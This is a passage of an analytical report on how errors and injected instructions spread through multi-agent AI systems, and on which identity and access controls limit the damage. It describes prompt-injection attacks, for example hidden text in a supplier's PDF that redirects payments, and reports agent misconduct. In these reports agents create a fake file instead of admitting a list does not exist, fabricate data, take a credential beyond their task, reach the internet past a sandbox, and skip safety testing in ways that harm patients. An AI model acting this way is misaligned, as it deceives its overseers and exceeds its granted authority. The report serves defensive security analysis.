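| 3 | 3.4 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.08 | 1.9 |

After one round the two checks look identical. In later rounds, the errors that the checker can catch die out, while those it cannot catch keep multiplying by 1.5. A company that measured only how many errors its checker caught would miss this difference, so it would also have to look at which errors got through.

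Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on the 20-step calculation. If the steps always failed together, only 2% of batches would contain a mistake instead of 33%, but every step in those batches would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier one. The spreading model assumes there are always new agents to reach, which is false in a team of four.

### One false notice, six frameworks

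Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six common frameworks for building teams of agents. They altered one agent's standing instructions to include a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. They then measured the share of agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

The frameworks connect agents in three shapes. LangChain and MetaGPT form a chain of four agents, each working from the output of earlier ones. LangGraph and CrewAI form a star, in which a coordinator hands out work and collects the results. AutoGen and CAMEL form a mesh, in which three agents share one conversation.

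In five of the six frameworks, the notice reached every agent in every run. In LangChain, it reached 89.2% of agents on average. In chains, it spread one agent at a time. When a coordinator accepted it, the coordinator passed it to all the workers. Some teams included a reviewer, but that did not reliably stop the spread.

In the star networks, the infection rate depended heavily on which agent received the notice first. The rate was 100% in both frameworks when the researchers planted the notice with the coordinator, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when they planted it with a worker. A worker's output goes only to the coordinator, so the error spreads further only if the coordinator accepts it.

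Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for an error to grow, βρ(A) > δ. Here β is the chance that one agent's faulty output leads a listener to adopt the error in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops an error it has adopted. The spectral radius, ρ(A), is calculated from the map of who hears whom and takes the place of k. If agents dropped every error after one round, δ would be 1 and the condition would be the same as kq > 1.

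In a calibration test with five agents, δ was never above 0.025, so errors could grow very easily. In the mesh, for example, ρ(A) is 4 and β was 0.37, so βρ(A) is about 1.5, well above δ. But the test's "error" was a random codeword that agents had no reason to reject, so these values may not apply to false statements that an agent could question.

The condition also misses one dangerous case, the one-way chain. In such a chain ρ(A) is zero, so the condition never holds, but the notice still reached every agent in MetaGPT's chain. Each agent passed it to the next without multiplying the error.

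The experiment's main weakness is that the notice was placed in an agent's standing instructions. Models are trained to follow these instructions, which makes an error there unusually persuasive, at least to the agent that receives it. In a separate test that simulated an attacker, Xie and colleagues put a false claim in an ordinary message. Stated plainly, the claim corrupted the final result in at most 12% of runs in almost every setting, although one combination of framework and task reached 47%. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in at least 77% of runs in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, CrewAI, it succeeded in 32% to 52%.

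So q can vary for the same agent, depending heavily on how official the error looks. Attackers can exploit this, but an honest mistake in a company's policy manual would also look official.

### When later agents corrected the mistakes

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors shrank as they passed between agents. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects such as photosynthesis, vaccines and black holes. Each later agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. They split every answer into single claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one, from 0 (well supported) to 1.

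In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also traced individual claims from one agent to the next. Later agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as unsupported as before, worsened 7.3% and dropped 11.4%.

Some of the improvement therefore came from agents saying less. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, because agents also removed or distorted correct claims. Omitting a doubtful sentence may be fine in an essay about black holes, but not when the task requires a specific value, such as the amount of a payment.

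The choice of models also explains part of the drop. Each model's average score matches the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last agent might have scored better because it was last or because it was LLaMA. A smaller test with the models in different orders suggests that both mattered. GPT-5.3's average improved from 0.418 when it went first to about 0.33 when it went last, but chains ending with LLaMA did better still, at about 0.27. Jamshidi and colleagues also list experiments on chains of five and seven agents and chains with planted errors, but give no separate results for them.

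Errors most likely shrank here and spread in the other experiment because an agent can correct only what it can recognize as wrong. Language models learn a lot about photosynthesis in training, but nothing about whether a particular company has moved its data. Most facts that matter to a business are private in this way. An agent can't tell from general knowledge whether an invoice total is right, so it has to compare the total with something else, such as the purchase order. Tests that use general knowledge therefore probably make errors look easier to correct than they would be in a company's accounts.

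### Predicting the whole from its parts

A company would like to know how fragile its own team of agents is without waiting for a failure. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to calculate this from measurements of each agent. Their method is called REPA, for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents:

1. Run the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error.
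2. Have a separate language model compare the two runs and score, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives four scores, for wrong facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.
3. From many such pairs, estimate two things for each agent: how the changes that reach it combine into a change in its input (A), and how a change in its input alters its output (M).
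4. For a new question, measure only the planted error. Then apply A and M for each agent in the order in which they run, and read off the predicted change in the final answer.

The change in an agent's input equals A times the changes that reach it, and the change in its output equals M times the change in its input. A and M are matrices (tables of numbers) because there are four scores.

As an example with one score and invented values, suppose an error changes the PDF reader's input by 0.4. The reader passes on 90% of any change, so its output changes by 0.36. The agent that matches invoices to purchase orders passes on half of that, or 0.18. The payment agent receives both outputs, with a weight of 0.3 on the reader's and 0.7 on the matcher's, so its input changes by 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.18, or about 0.23. If it passes on 80%, the payment instruction changes by about 0.19. REPA adds up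 the effects along every route from the error to the final output in this way, including the route that bypasses the matcher.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and six team layouts, including chains, votes, debates and meshes. Its ranking of conditions, from least to most affected by errors, had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The best alternative, which related the planted error directly to the final answer and left out the individual agents, scored 0.36 to 0.58. Knowing how agents respond and how they connect therefore helps with the ranking.

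REPA is much less useful for predicting the size of the damage. Its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the alternative. A company could use the method to identify which of two layouts is more fragile, but not to predict how badly either will fail.

The researchers also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions from ten subject areas and question sets. REPA's correlation averaged 0.81 across the ten, but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. One problem with the main test is that the model scoring the changes was given a description of the planted error, with an instruction to ignore it. The same model scored both the planted error and the final answer, so its scoring biases may account for some of the agreement.

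REPA can also trace a failure back to its source. In a test with one agent disabled, it found the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method based only on how much each agent had changed.

In the same experiments, planting a factual error in the input that all the agents shared cut the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Giving the error to only one agent cut accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. In one mesh, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8%. The largest of the three models was the most accurate when no error was planted, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

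A wrong entry in a shared source, such as a ledger, a customer database or a company wiki, is likely to do more harm than the same mistake in a single agent's instructions, which would leave the other agents with the correct fact. When all the agents read the wrong entry, none of them has the information to contradict it.

### Shared models and unverified handoffs

Agents that run on the same model can also make the same errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, calls this "model monoculture". The paper treats this as a risk even in the simplest of its three tiers of governance, where one organization runs every agent.

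The report cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong options, two models that erred independently would match only a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so similar training may not explain all of the extra agreement. The 60% figure is for pairs of different models, and two copies of one model would presumably agree even more often. Using another company's model as the checker should therefore help, though less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

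Voting among agents is less reliable when they make the same errors. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the vote is unanimous. Agents also tend to change their answers to agree with the others, so a correct minority can end up joining a wrong majority. The report recommends collecting each agent's answer before showing it anyone else's.

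The other main risk factor is the handoff, when one agent passes its work to the next. Most agents can hand over ordinary prose, and the receiver may fill any gaps with assumptions. In an example from the report, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot asks the booking agent to arrange the trip but doesn't specify the departure city or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

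A form with fixed fields would have prevented this, because the blank fields would have stopped the booking. The report describes such forms as among the most effective ways to prevent cascades. They work well for missing information but less well for wrong information. In the invoice example, the misread total of $418,000 would still be a valid entry in the "amount" field. Catching it requires a payment limit or a comparison with the purchase order.

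Checking each handoff is not enough if the team started with the wrong plan. The report describes Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. A person or an agent also has to compare the finished work with the original request.

### Agents that check less in a team

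Agents can easily miss that final comparison when each has its own part of the job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams can accomplish more than a single agent but behave less safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) reused some of their tasks in *Aligning AI Teams* to find out why.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible because catching 95% of the cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

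The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. They repeated the comparison with five models, running each setup about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

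Results from a second task contradict the idea that better models make worse teams. The agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on its own, or in a team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

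Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. In psychology, the term describes how people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to about 4 points. The link was weaker in the recommender task, where these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

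This is good evidence of the cause, but not proof. The researchers measured these behaviors by having another Claude model read the transcripts, and they told it how each run had turned out. The model had to support every judgment with a quotation, but knowing that a run had ended badly may still have influenced what it looked for.

The agents' behavior also has a simpler explanation than the human comparison suggests. The manager gave each coder one module, and developers train models to follow instructions closely, so a coder that stays within its module is doing as it was told. In other circumstances a company wants agents to stay within their assigned task, which the agent at PocketOS did not do when it went looking for a token.

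Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Having agents review each other's code made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped the two most capable models in the sepsis task, but not consistently elsewhere. Making every coder personally responsible for safety in its instructions didn't close the sepsis gap.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of a single agent. It did nearly as well in the recommender task, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The document seems to work differently from the lead. It probably made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it didn't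 make them test more.

The safety lead could change any file in the project, whoever wrote it. That is sensible in a test, but it conflicts with least privilege. In a live system, an agent with that much access could also damage any part of the system, and its credential would be the most useful one for an attacker to steal. A company could instead let the lead inspect all the work and block its release, but leave changes to the agents that own each part. The experiment didn't test that arrangement, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

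### From wrong answers to live systems

Most of these experiments tracked wrong answers in question-answering tasks. The studies by Yu and colleagues and by Jamshidi and colleagues used only such tasks. Xie and colleagues added data analysis and mathematics, and Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write software and consulting proposals, but both studies used test environments. None of the four studies measured whether an error led an agent to misuse a credential, or whether it spread from one company to another.

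Live systems could let through more errors than tests do, or fewer. Ordinary software rejects many errors that a language model might accept. For example, a database can reject an unknown customer number, and a bank can reject a payment to an account that doesn't exist. But a bank will accept almost any payment within the token's scope, so q is close to 1 for wrong payments of that kind. A wrong payment also still has to be recovered after somebody corrects the figure behind it, whereas a wrong answer in a test does no further harm once the run ends.

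A few live cases do show agents influencing each other. During the intrusion at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue the attack, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. As with the "confession" at PocketOS, the stated reason may not be the real cause, but the message shows that the information the agent was working from included other agents' actions.

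The clearest case of an error spreading without an attack comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how, in mid-2025, four of them were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person contact list that didn't exist and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named to look like an export of the list instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed.

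The four agents searched for the list for four days, spending more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the error from spreading. The search ended only when a person stepped in, and the project later banned o3 after months of similar fabrications.

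## Why do ordinary permission systems fit agents badly?

An error passed between agents does little harm until it reaches one that can act on it. The harm then depends on that agent's permissions, and most systems that issue permissions predate agents. When Hardt set out the current version of OAuth in 2012, he used the example of a printing service that needed a customer's photos.

### What OAuth takes for granted

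OAuth works best when a person is present to consent, a single application acts for that person, and the application's code uses the permission predictably. An agent can violate all three conditions in one task.

OAuth lets an agent keep working after its user has left, but someone still has to approve its access in advance. A finance manager setting up an invoice agent can't know what access it will need, because the model hasn't chosen its steps yet. If the agent finds at step nine that it needs a contract, it must either wait for her approval or already have access to the contracts.

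Asking the user for permission every time causes a different problem. In *Back to the Future*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2026, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone login prompts until they accept one.

OAuth also expects one application to deal directly with one service, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says it handles that case well. But if a coding agent passes part of a developer's job to a ticketing agent, OAuth would need several nested tokens to represent this handoff, as *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) notes. The paper adds that a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it.

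A traditional program may hold a broad permission and use only a small part of it, because its programmer wrote only a few actions. Crane created the Railway token at PocketOS to edit web addresses. The token could also delete a database, but this did no harm while only software written for editing addresses used it. An agent can try anything the token allows, including actions that nobody thought of when they set its scope.

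### Five common faults

Companies connect agents to these systems anyway, often in ways that make the mismatch worse.

Sometimes the agent uses the user's own token, so the invoice agent's changes appear in the logs under the finance manager's name. Token exchange, an OAuth extension, can identify the user and the agent in separate fields of the token, but this helps only if the service records both.

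Several agents may share one API key. If a key used by a company's invoice, payroll and reporting agents leaks, cancelling it stops all three, and the company may never learn which one leaked it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by the vendor Gravitee in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities.

A sub-agent can also inherit all the permissions of the agent above it. The ticketing agent only needs to open a ticket, but with a copy of the coding agent's token it could rewrite the code as well.

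Some systems check permissions only at startup. In an invented example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a customer support agent includes a scheduling component from another firm, with broad access granted at startup. An attacker takes over the component. The agent still relies on its stored approval, so it runs account functions that should need a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

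Credentials can remain valid after the task is done. An agent might need only twenty minutes to finish the year-end accounts but have a token that works for months. Context.ai was closing its Office Suite when the break-in happened, but the tokens it held for users' accounts still worked.

Borrowed and shared credentials mainly make it harder to tell who did something. The other three faults mainly increase how much damage a failure can do, whether or not an attacker is involved.

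### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A program can also misuse a permission it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. They could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

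Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to put their notes there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the list of blocked names whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

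Hardy argued that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it, so the trick would fail.

Prompt injection can put an agent in the compiler's position. An outsider plants text where the agent will read it, intending the agent to follow the instructions it contains. Suppose a supplier's PDF contains an instruction in white text to pay all open invoices into a new account. The supplier has no access to the manufacturer's bank, but the agent does. If the model follows the instruction and requests the payments, the client attaches the usual token, and the bank receives a valid request within the token's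 scope. Otsuka and colleagues observe that every credential check can pass while the agent carries out an attacker's instructions.

The simple fixes fail here for much the same reasons. The agent can't ignore what suppliers write, because it needs the invoice to find out how much to pay and where to send the money, and nobody can list every harmful sentence in advance.

An agent is also harder to fix than a compiler. In Hardy's compiler, separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging notes, so a programmer could mark which authority each piece should use. The model receives the manager's goal and the supplier's text together, and its payment request doesn't reliably show which one prompted it. Capabilities would help if the manager gave the agent permission to pay one named account for each purchase order. But if the agent keeps a general permission to make payments, the hidden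 text only has to trigger a payment request.

### Too much authority at every step

Several of these problems occur together in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a procurement agent, which approves purchases and writes to vendors. The last column of the table gives a plausible minimum for each step, which the guidance doesn't specify.

| Step | What happens | What the job needed |
|---|---|---|
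| Setup | The company grants broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, to reduce friction | Approving purchases up to a limit, writing to vendors and reading contracts |
| Review | The company evaluates the permissions only at deployment | Another review when the agent's duties or tools change |
| Reliance | Other agents come to trust the agent's actions without checking them | Evidence with each approval, such as a matching purchase order |
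| Added tool | A low-risk tool in the agent's workflow gives whoever controls it a way to use the agent's access | Access only to the tool's own function |
| Attack | An attacker takes over the tool and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments | No power for the tool to start either action |
| Records | The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection | An entry that also identifies the tool behind the request |

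A review of tokens would find the excess access an agent was given at setup. It would miss the authority the agent gained when others began to trust it, because no administrator granted that authority and it isn't listed in any token's scope.

The guidance also combines two ways of using the agent's access that call for different responses. It describes the attacker as inheriting the agent's privileges, and then as sending requests that make the agent act as a confused deputy. If the attacker has copied the agent's token, the company has to cancel it, but if the attacker can only send requests through the tool, disconnecting the tool stops new ones.

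Least privilege would have reduced the damage at most of these steps, but some risk would have remained. An agent that approves payments needs that permission to do its job, so an attacker who controls it could still approve some payments below the limit.

### Do agents need new standards?

Otsuka and colleagues argue that better engineering alone won't close the gaps, largely because of how agents delegate work. For example, the finance manager might authorize an orchestrator, which passes work to a payment agent, which calls a currency agent. The researchers report that no deployed protocol can prove, three or four steps along such a chain, which person authorized which agent to do what.

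Each handoff, from the manager through the three agents, should also keep the permissions the same or narrow them. A service can enforce this only if it can compare the permissions before and after the handoff. The accounting provider might call a permission "invoices.pay" and the bank might call one "payments.write", and without a shared vocabulary, the service can't tell whether one includes the other.

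Token exchange partly solves this, because its "act" field can list several agents in order. But *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field identifies the agents without recording the limits on each. The authorization server also writes the field without confirmation from the agent that delegated the work. Under the current rules, the earlier agents in the list are "informational only" (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*).

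Ibrahim and Li propose treating each delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds". The system would check these conditions at every request, along with the agent's scope and the company's existing rules, which the company would not have to rewrite. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on synthetic data, but these don't show how many real failures it would prevent.

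The opposing view is that suitable tools exist and companies don't use them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of six companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, treats an agent as another kind of running program. Existing standards can give such a program its own identity, credentials that expire quickly, and tokens that identify both the agent and its user. In slides for a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth, Kasselman and colleagues warned of "a tendency to invent new 'AI' protocols".

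Fisher and Galluzzo likewise say that shared credentials, long-lived tokens and broad access are decades-old problems, and that companies can already issue short-lived, tightly limited tokens. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the gap is between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organizations have put in place.

The main incidents of 2025 and 2026 support this second view. At PocketOS, Drift and Vercel, the known causes were tokens with too much access, stolen tokens and permissive settings. None of these breaches depended on a missing record of delegation. Okta blocked the stolen Drift tokens with a setting that Salesforce already offered. Railway had no token limited to editing addresses, although OAuth had supported such scopes for years.

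This evidence is less informative about long chains of agents, which played no part in those cases. Companies might also miss failures in such chains because they can't trace them.

Kasselman and colleagues also rely on several specifications that are still drafts, so "existing tools" overstates what is available. They acknowledge that getting a user's approval partway through a task may need more work. They leave out how to turn a task described in ordinary language into a list of permissions, which is a large omission because the assumption that code is predictable fails at that step.

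In April, Otsuka and colleagues noted that the security section of an earlier version still read "TODO Security". By July the section had two short paragraphs, which mostly refer readers to each standard's own security advice. That advice may not cover problems that arise from combining the standards.

The two camps overlap. Aaron Parecki of Okta co-wrote both the guide by Kasselman and colleagues and the delegation-chain proposal by Liu and colleagues. A company whose agents share a key or keep tokens for months has little reason to wait for a new standard, because it can fix both problems now. The case for a common format is strongest when agents from several companies work together, since no single company can set the rules for the whole chain.

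Neither approach would stop prompt injection. A perfect delegation record would show that the finance manager had authorized the payment agent, but not that a supplier's PDF had prompted the payment. Kasselman and colleagues require companies to keep credentials away from the language model. This prevents hidden text from extracting a token, but the text can still influence how the client uses that token.

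### Where the standards work stands

The IETF's working group on identity for running programs has adopted the guide to existing standards, and the group's own version replaced Kasselman and colleagues' draft in September 2026. Adoption means the group will develop the text, not that it has approved a standard. No delegation-chain format has yet prevailed.

Liu and colleagues have proposed a format for delegation chains, and Prasad and colleagues have proposed another, which has six variants. Another draft at the IETF builds its chain from existing OAuth parts, with no new cryptography. According to the IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), companies often invent their own conventions, so a service can't reliably determine who authorized a request that comes from elsewhere.

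*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September to re-examine its older assumptions. In November, the IETF met in San Francisco and discussed a more basic problem. OAuth identifies client software, but its users haven't always distinguished a program from one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates sub-agents. What a service needs to know about a sub-agent is an open question, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026).

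NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and which standards might need to change. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed it with the August post and a set of design principles in October.

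Another session at the San Francisco meeting dealt with tracing what agents do. In May, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) had argued that existing audit systems often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what. But fuller records carry a privacy risk. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. If every service along the chain received the full request, the airline could learn about the interview as well as the condition.

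## Which access controls limit how far a failure reaches?

To limit the damage from a failure, a company has to restrict what each agent can do before anything goes wrong, because even a perfect record of who authorized a payment doesn't stop the payment. A small example of delegation is enough to compare the main ways of restricting agents.

Suppose the finance manager lets the orchestrator read invoices and pay up to $500. The orchestrator needs the total on invoice 17, so at 10:00 it lets the PDF reader read that one invoice for five minutes. The invoice contains hidden text written by an attacker, who by 10:02 controls the reader's model. If the orchestrator had passed on its own token, the attacker could now read every invoice and spend $500.

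### Separate identities and short lifetimes

A company can give each agent its own identity, which the agent proves with a cryptographic key instead of a shared password. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, provides such identities and replaces the keys automatically. With a separate identity, the reader agent can have its own permissions, and the company can cut it off without stopping the orchestrator. A separate identity makes an agent easier to trace, but an agent with access to everything can still do just as much damage unless the company also restricts its permissions.

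Expiry limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token. The reader's token stops working at 10:05, which leaves the attacker three minutes. That may be enough to steal data, since the Drift attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. But that attacker had first spent days studying the account, which five-minute tokens would have made much harder if the stolen credentials had not included refresh tokens.

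### Tokens that are useless to a thief

Instead of a bearer token, a service can require one that is tied to the program that requested it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out how this works:

1. The client creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and shares the public one.
2. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
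3. With every later request, the client sends the token and a new signed proof. The proof covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks that the proof matches both the request and the key tied to the token, and refuses the request if either check fails.

Someone who has copied only the token can't produce the proof in step 3. Mutual TLS provides the same protection through the encrypted connection. The client identifies itself with a certificate when it connects, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. DPoP is meant for cases where mutual TLS is impractical, such as browser applications.

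Both methods protect against theft, but not against a hijacked agent that still has its key. Fett and colleagues see "most likely no feasible defense" at this level against malicious code running inside a browser application, other than keeping the code out. A DPoP proof also leaves out the request body, which would normally contain a payment's amount, and relies on the encrypted connection to protect it.

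Whether binding tokens to private keys would have stopped the Drift thefts depends on where Drift kept the keys. An attacker who found the tokens and private keys in the same place could have copied both. If the keys had been in hardware they couldn't be copied from, the attacker would have had to send every request from inside Drift's systems, where Drift would have had a better chance of noticing them.

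### Permissions that can only shrink

The reader should receive less authority than the orchestrator. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines one way to do this, an extension to OAuth called token exchange. The orchestrator sends its token to the authorization server and gets back a different one for the reader. The server can give the new token less authority, but someone has to write the rules that decide how much less.

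Macaroons, a token format from 2014, build the narrowing into the token. Whoever holds a macaroon can add conditions to it, called caveats, but can't remove any. The issuer starts by computing a signature s₀ from a secret key and the token's identifier. The orchestrator then adds two caveats with a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

s₁ = H(s₀, "read invoice 17 only")

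s₂ = H(s₁, "before 10:05")

The reader receives the caveats and s₂. It would need s₁ to remove the time limit, but it can't compute s₁ from s₂. The accounting service has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and check that the request meets every caveat. Unlike token exchange, this method lets the orchestrator narrow the token without contacting the issuer.

Even when every token has narrow permissions, agents that share a limit can exceed it together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and passes that permission to two others. Each obeys its limit, but together they buy two items. Similarly, an orchestrator allowed to spend $500 could authorize two payment agents to spend $500 each, and together they could spend $1,000.

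Agents that share a budget need a common record of what is left. The system has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last $500. Retrying a payment request that timed out can also cause a double payment, because the bank may have paid the first time. Ordinary software gives both attempts the same identifier so the bank can recognize the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan after the timeout, split the payment or switch tools, so the second attempt no longer looks like a repeat.

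Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a stricter control for payments. Their system would reserve the money, then issue a credential that works once, for one exact payee and amount. They are executives of ChainIT, which is developing the system.

### A check on every call

The service itself, or separate software between it and the agent, has to check each request against these limits. The model can't do this check because a hijacked model would approve its own requests.

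Microsoft uses agents to help run the network equipment in hundreds of data centers. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how each request combines the identity of the agent with that of the person it is working for, so the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. The software then checks, in order, whether the agent may use the platform, the tool, the specific function of the tool and the particular values in the request, and whether the circumstances are right, such as an incident being open. It blocks any request that fails a check.

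A simple permission list lacks the check on values. Under a general permission to read invoices, the checking software would let the reader open all of them. Zhou and Zhang describe how such details get lost when a user approves sending one summary to Alice but the system turns that approval into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service can then check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

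### Walls in the network

Network segmentation divides a network so that each machine can connect only to destinations its owner has listed. The PDF reader needs to reach the accounting service and the orchestrator. If the network blocks everything else, the hijacked reader can't send the invoice to the attacker's website. Token limits can't prevent that, because sending data to the attacker's website doesn't require a token.

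Microsoft's agents can connect to network devices only through a proxy, which lets them read from a device but not change it. Any permitted connection could still let an agent get past its restrictions, as OpenAI found when its agents reached the internet through an internal service for software packages.

### What the hijacked reader can still do

With all these controls in place and working, the attacker's position at 10:02 is as follows.

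| Action | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 17 until 10:05 | Yes | The grant covers it |
| Use what it has read after 10:05 | Yes | Expiry only stops new requests |
| Report a false total or bank account to the orchestrator | Yes | None of the controls checks whether the report is true |
| Read invoice 18 | No | The token covers one invoice |
| Make a payment | No | The orchestrator didn't pass on that permission |
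| Extend its own access, or give another agent more than it has | No | Caveats can't be removed |
| Hand the attacker a token that works elsewhere | No | The token is tied to the reader's key |
| Send the invoice to an outside website | No | The network blocks the connection |

The false report is the dangerous one because the orchestrator acts on it. Suppose invoice 17 is for $48, and the reader reports $480 and a new account number. The orchestrator may pay up to $500, so it sends $480 to the attacker. Both agents have stayed within their grants, and every check has passed. The hijacked reader can therefore cost the company up to $500, although it can't make a payment itself. If the manager meant the $500 limit to apply to each payment rather than the total, the attacker could take more by repeating the trick with other invoices.

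Restricting the orchestrator's permissions would help more than any change to the reader. If the orchestrator could pay only the account on file for each supplier, an attacker could still cause an overpayment but couldn't collect the money.

### "Delegation Without Trust"

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) provide the most direct test of these controls together in *Delegation Without Trust*, published on August 31. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product that controls what agents can do. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the controls can still keep the agent within the authority it was given. This is a sensible standard, since nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection.

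They consider four threats: a confused deputy, token theft, a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs, and privilege escalation, in which injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions its task doesn't require.

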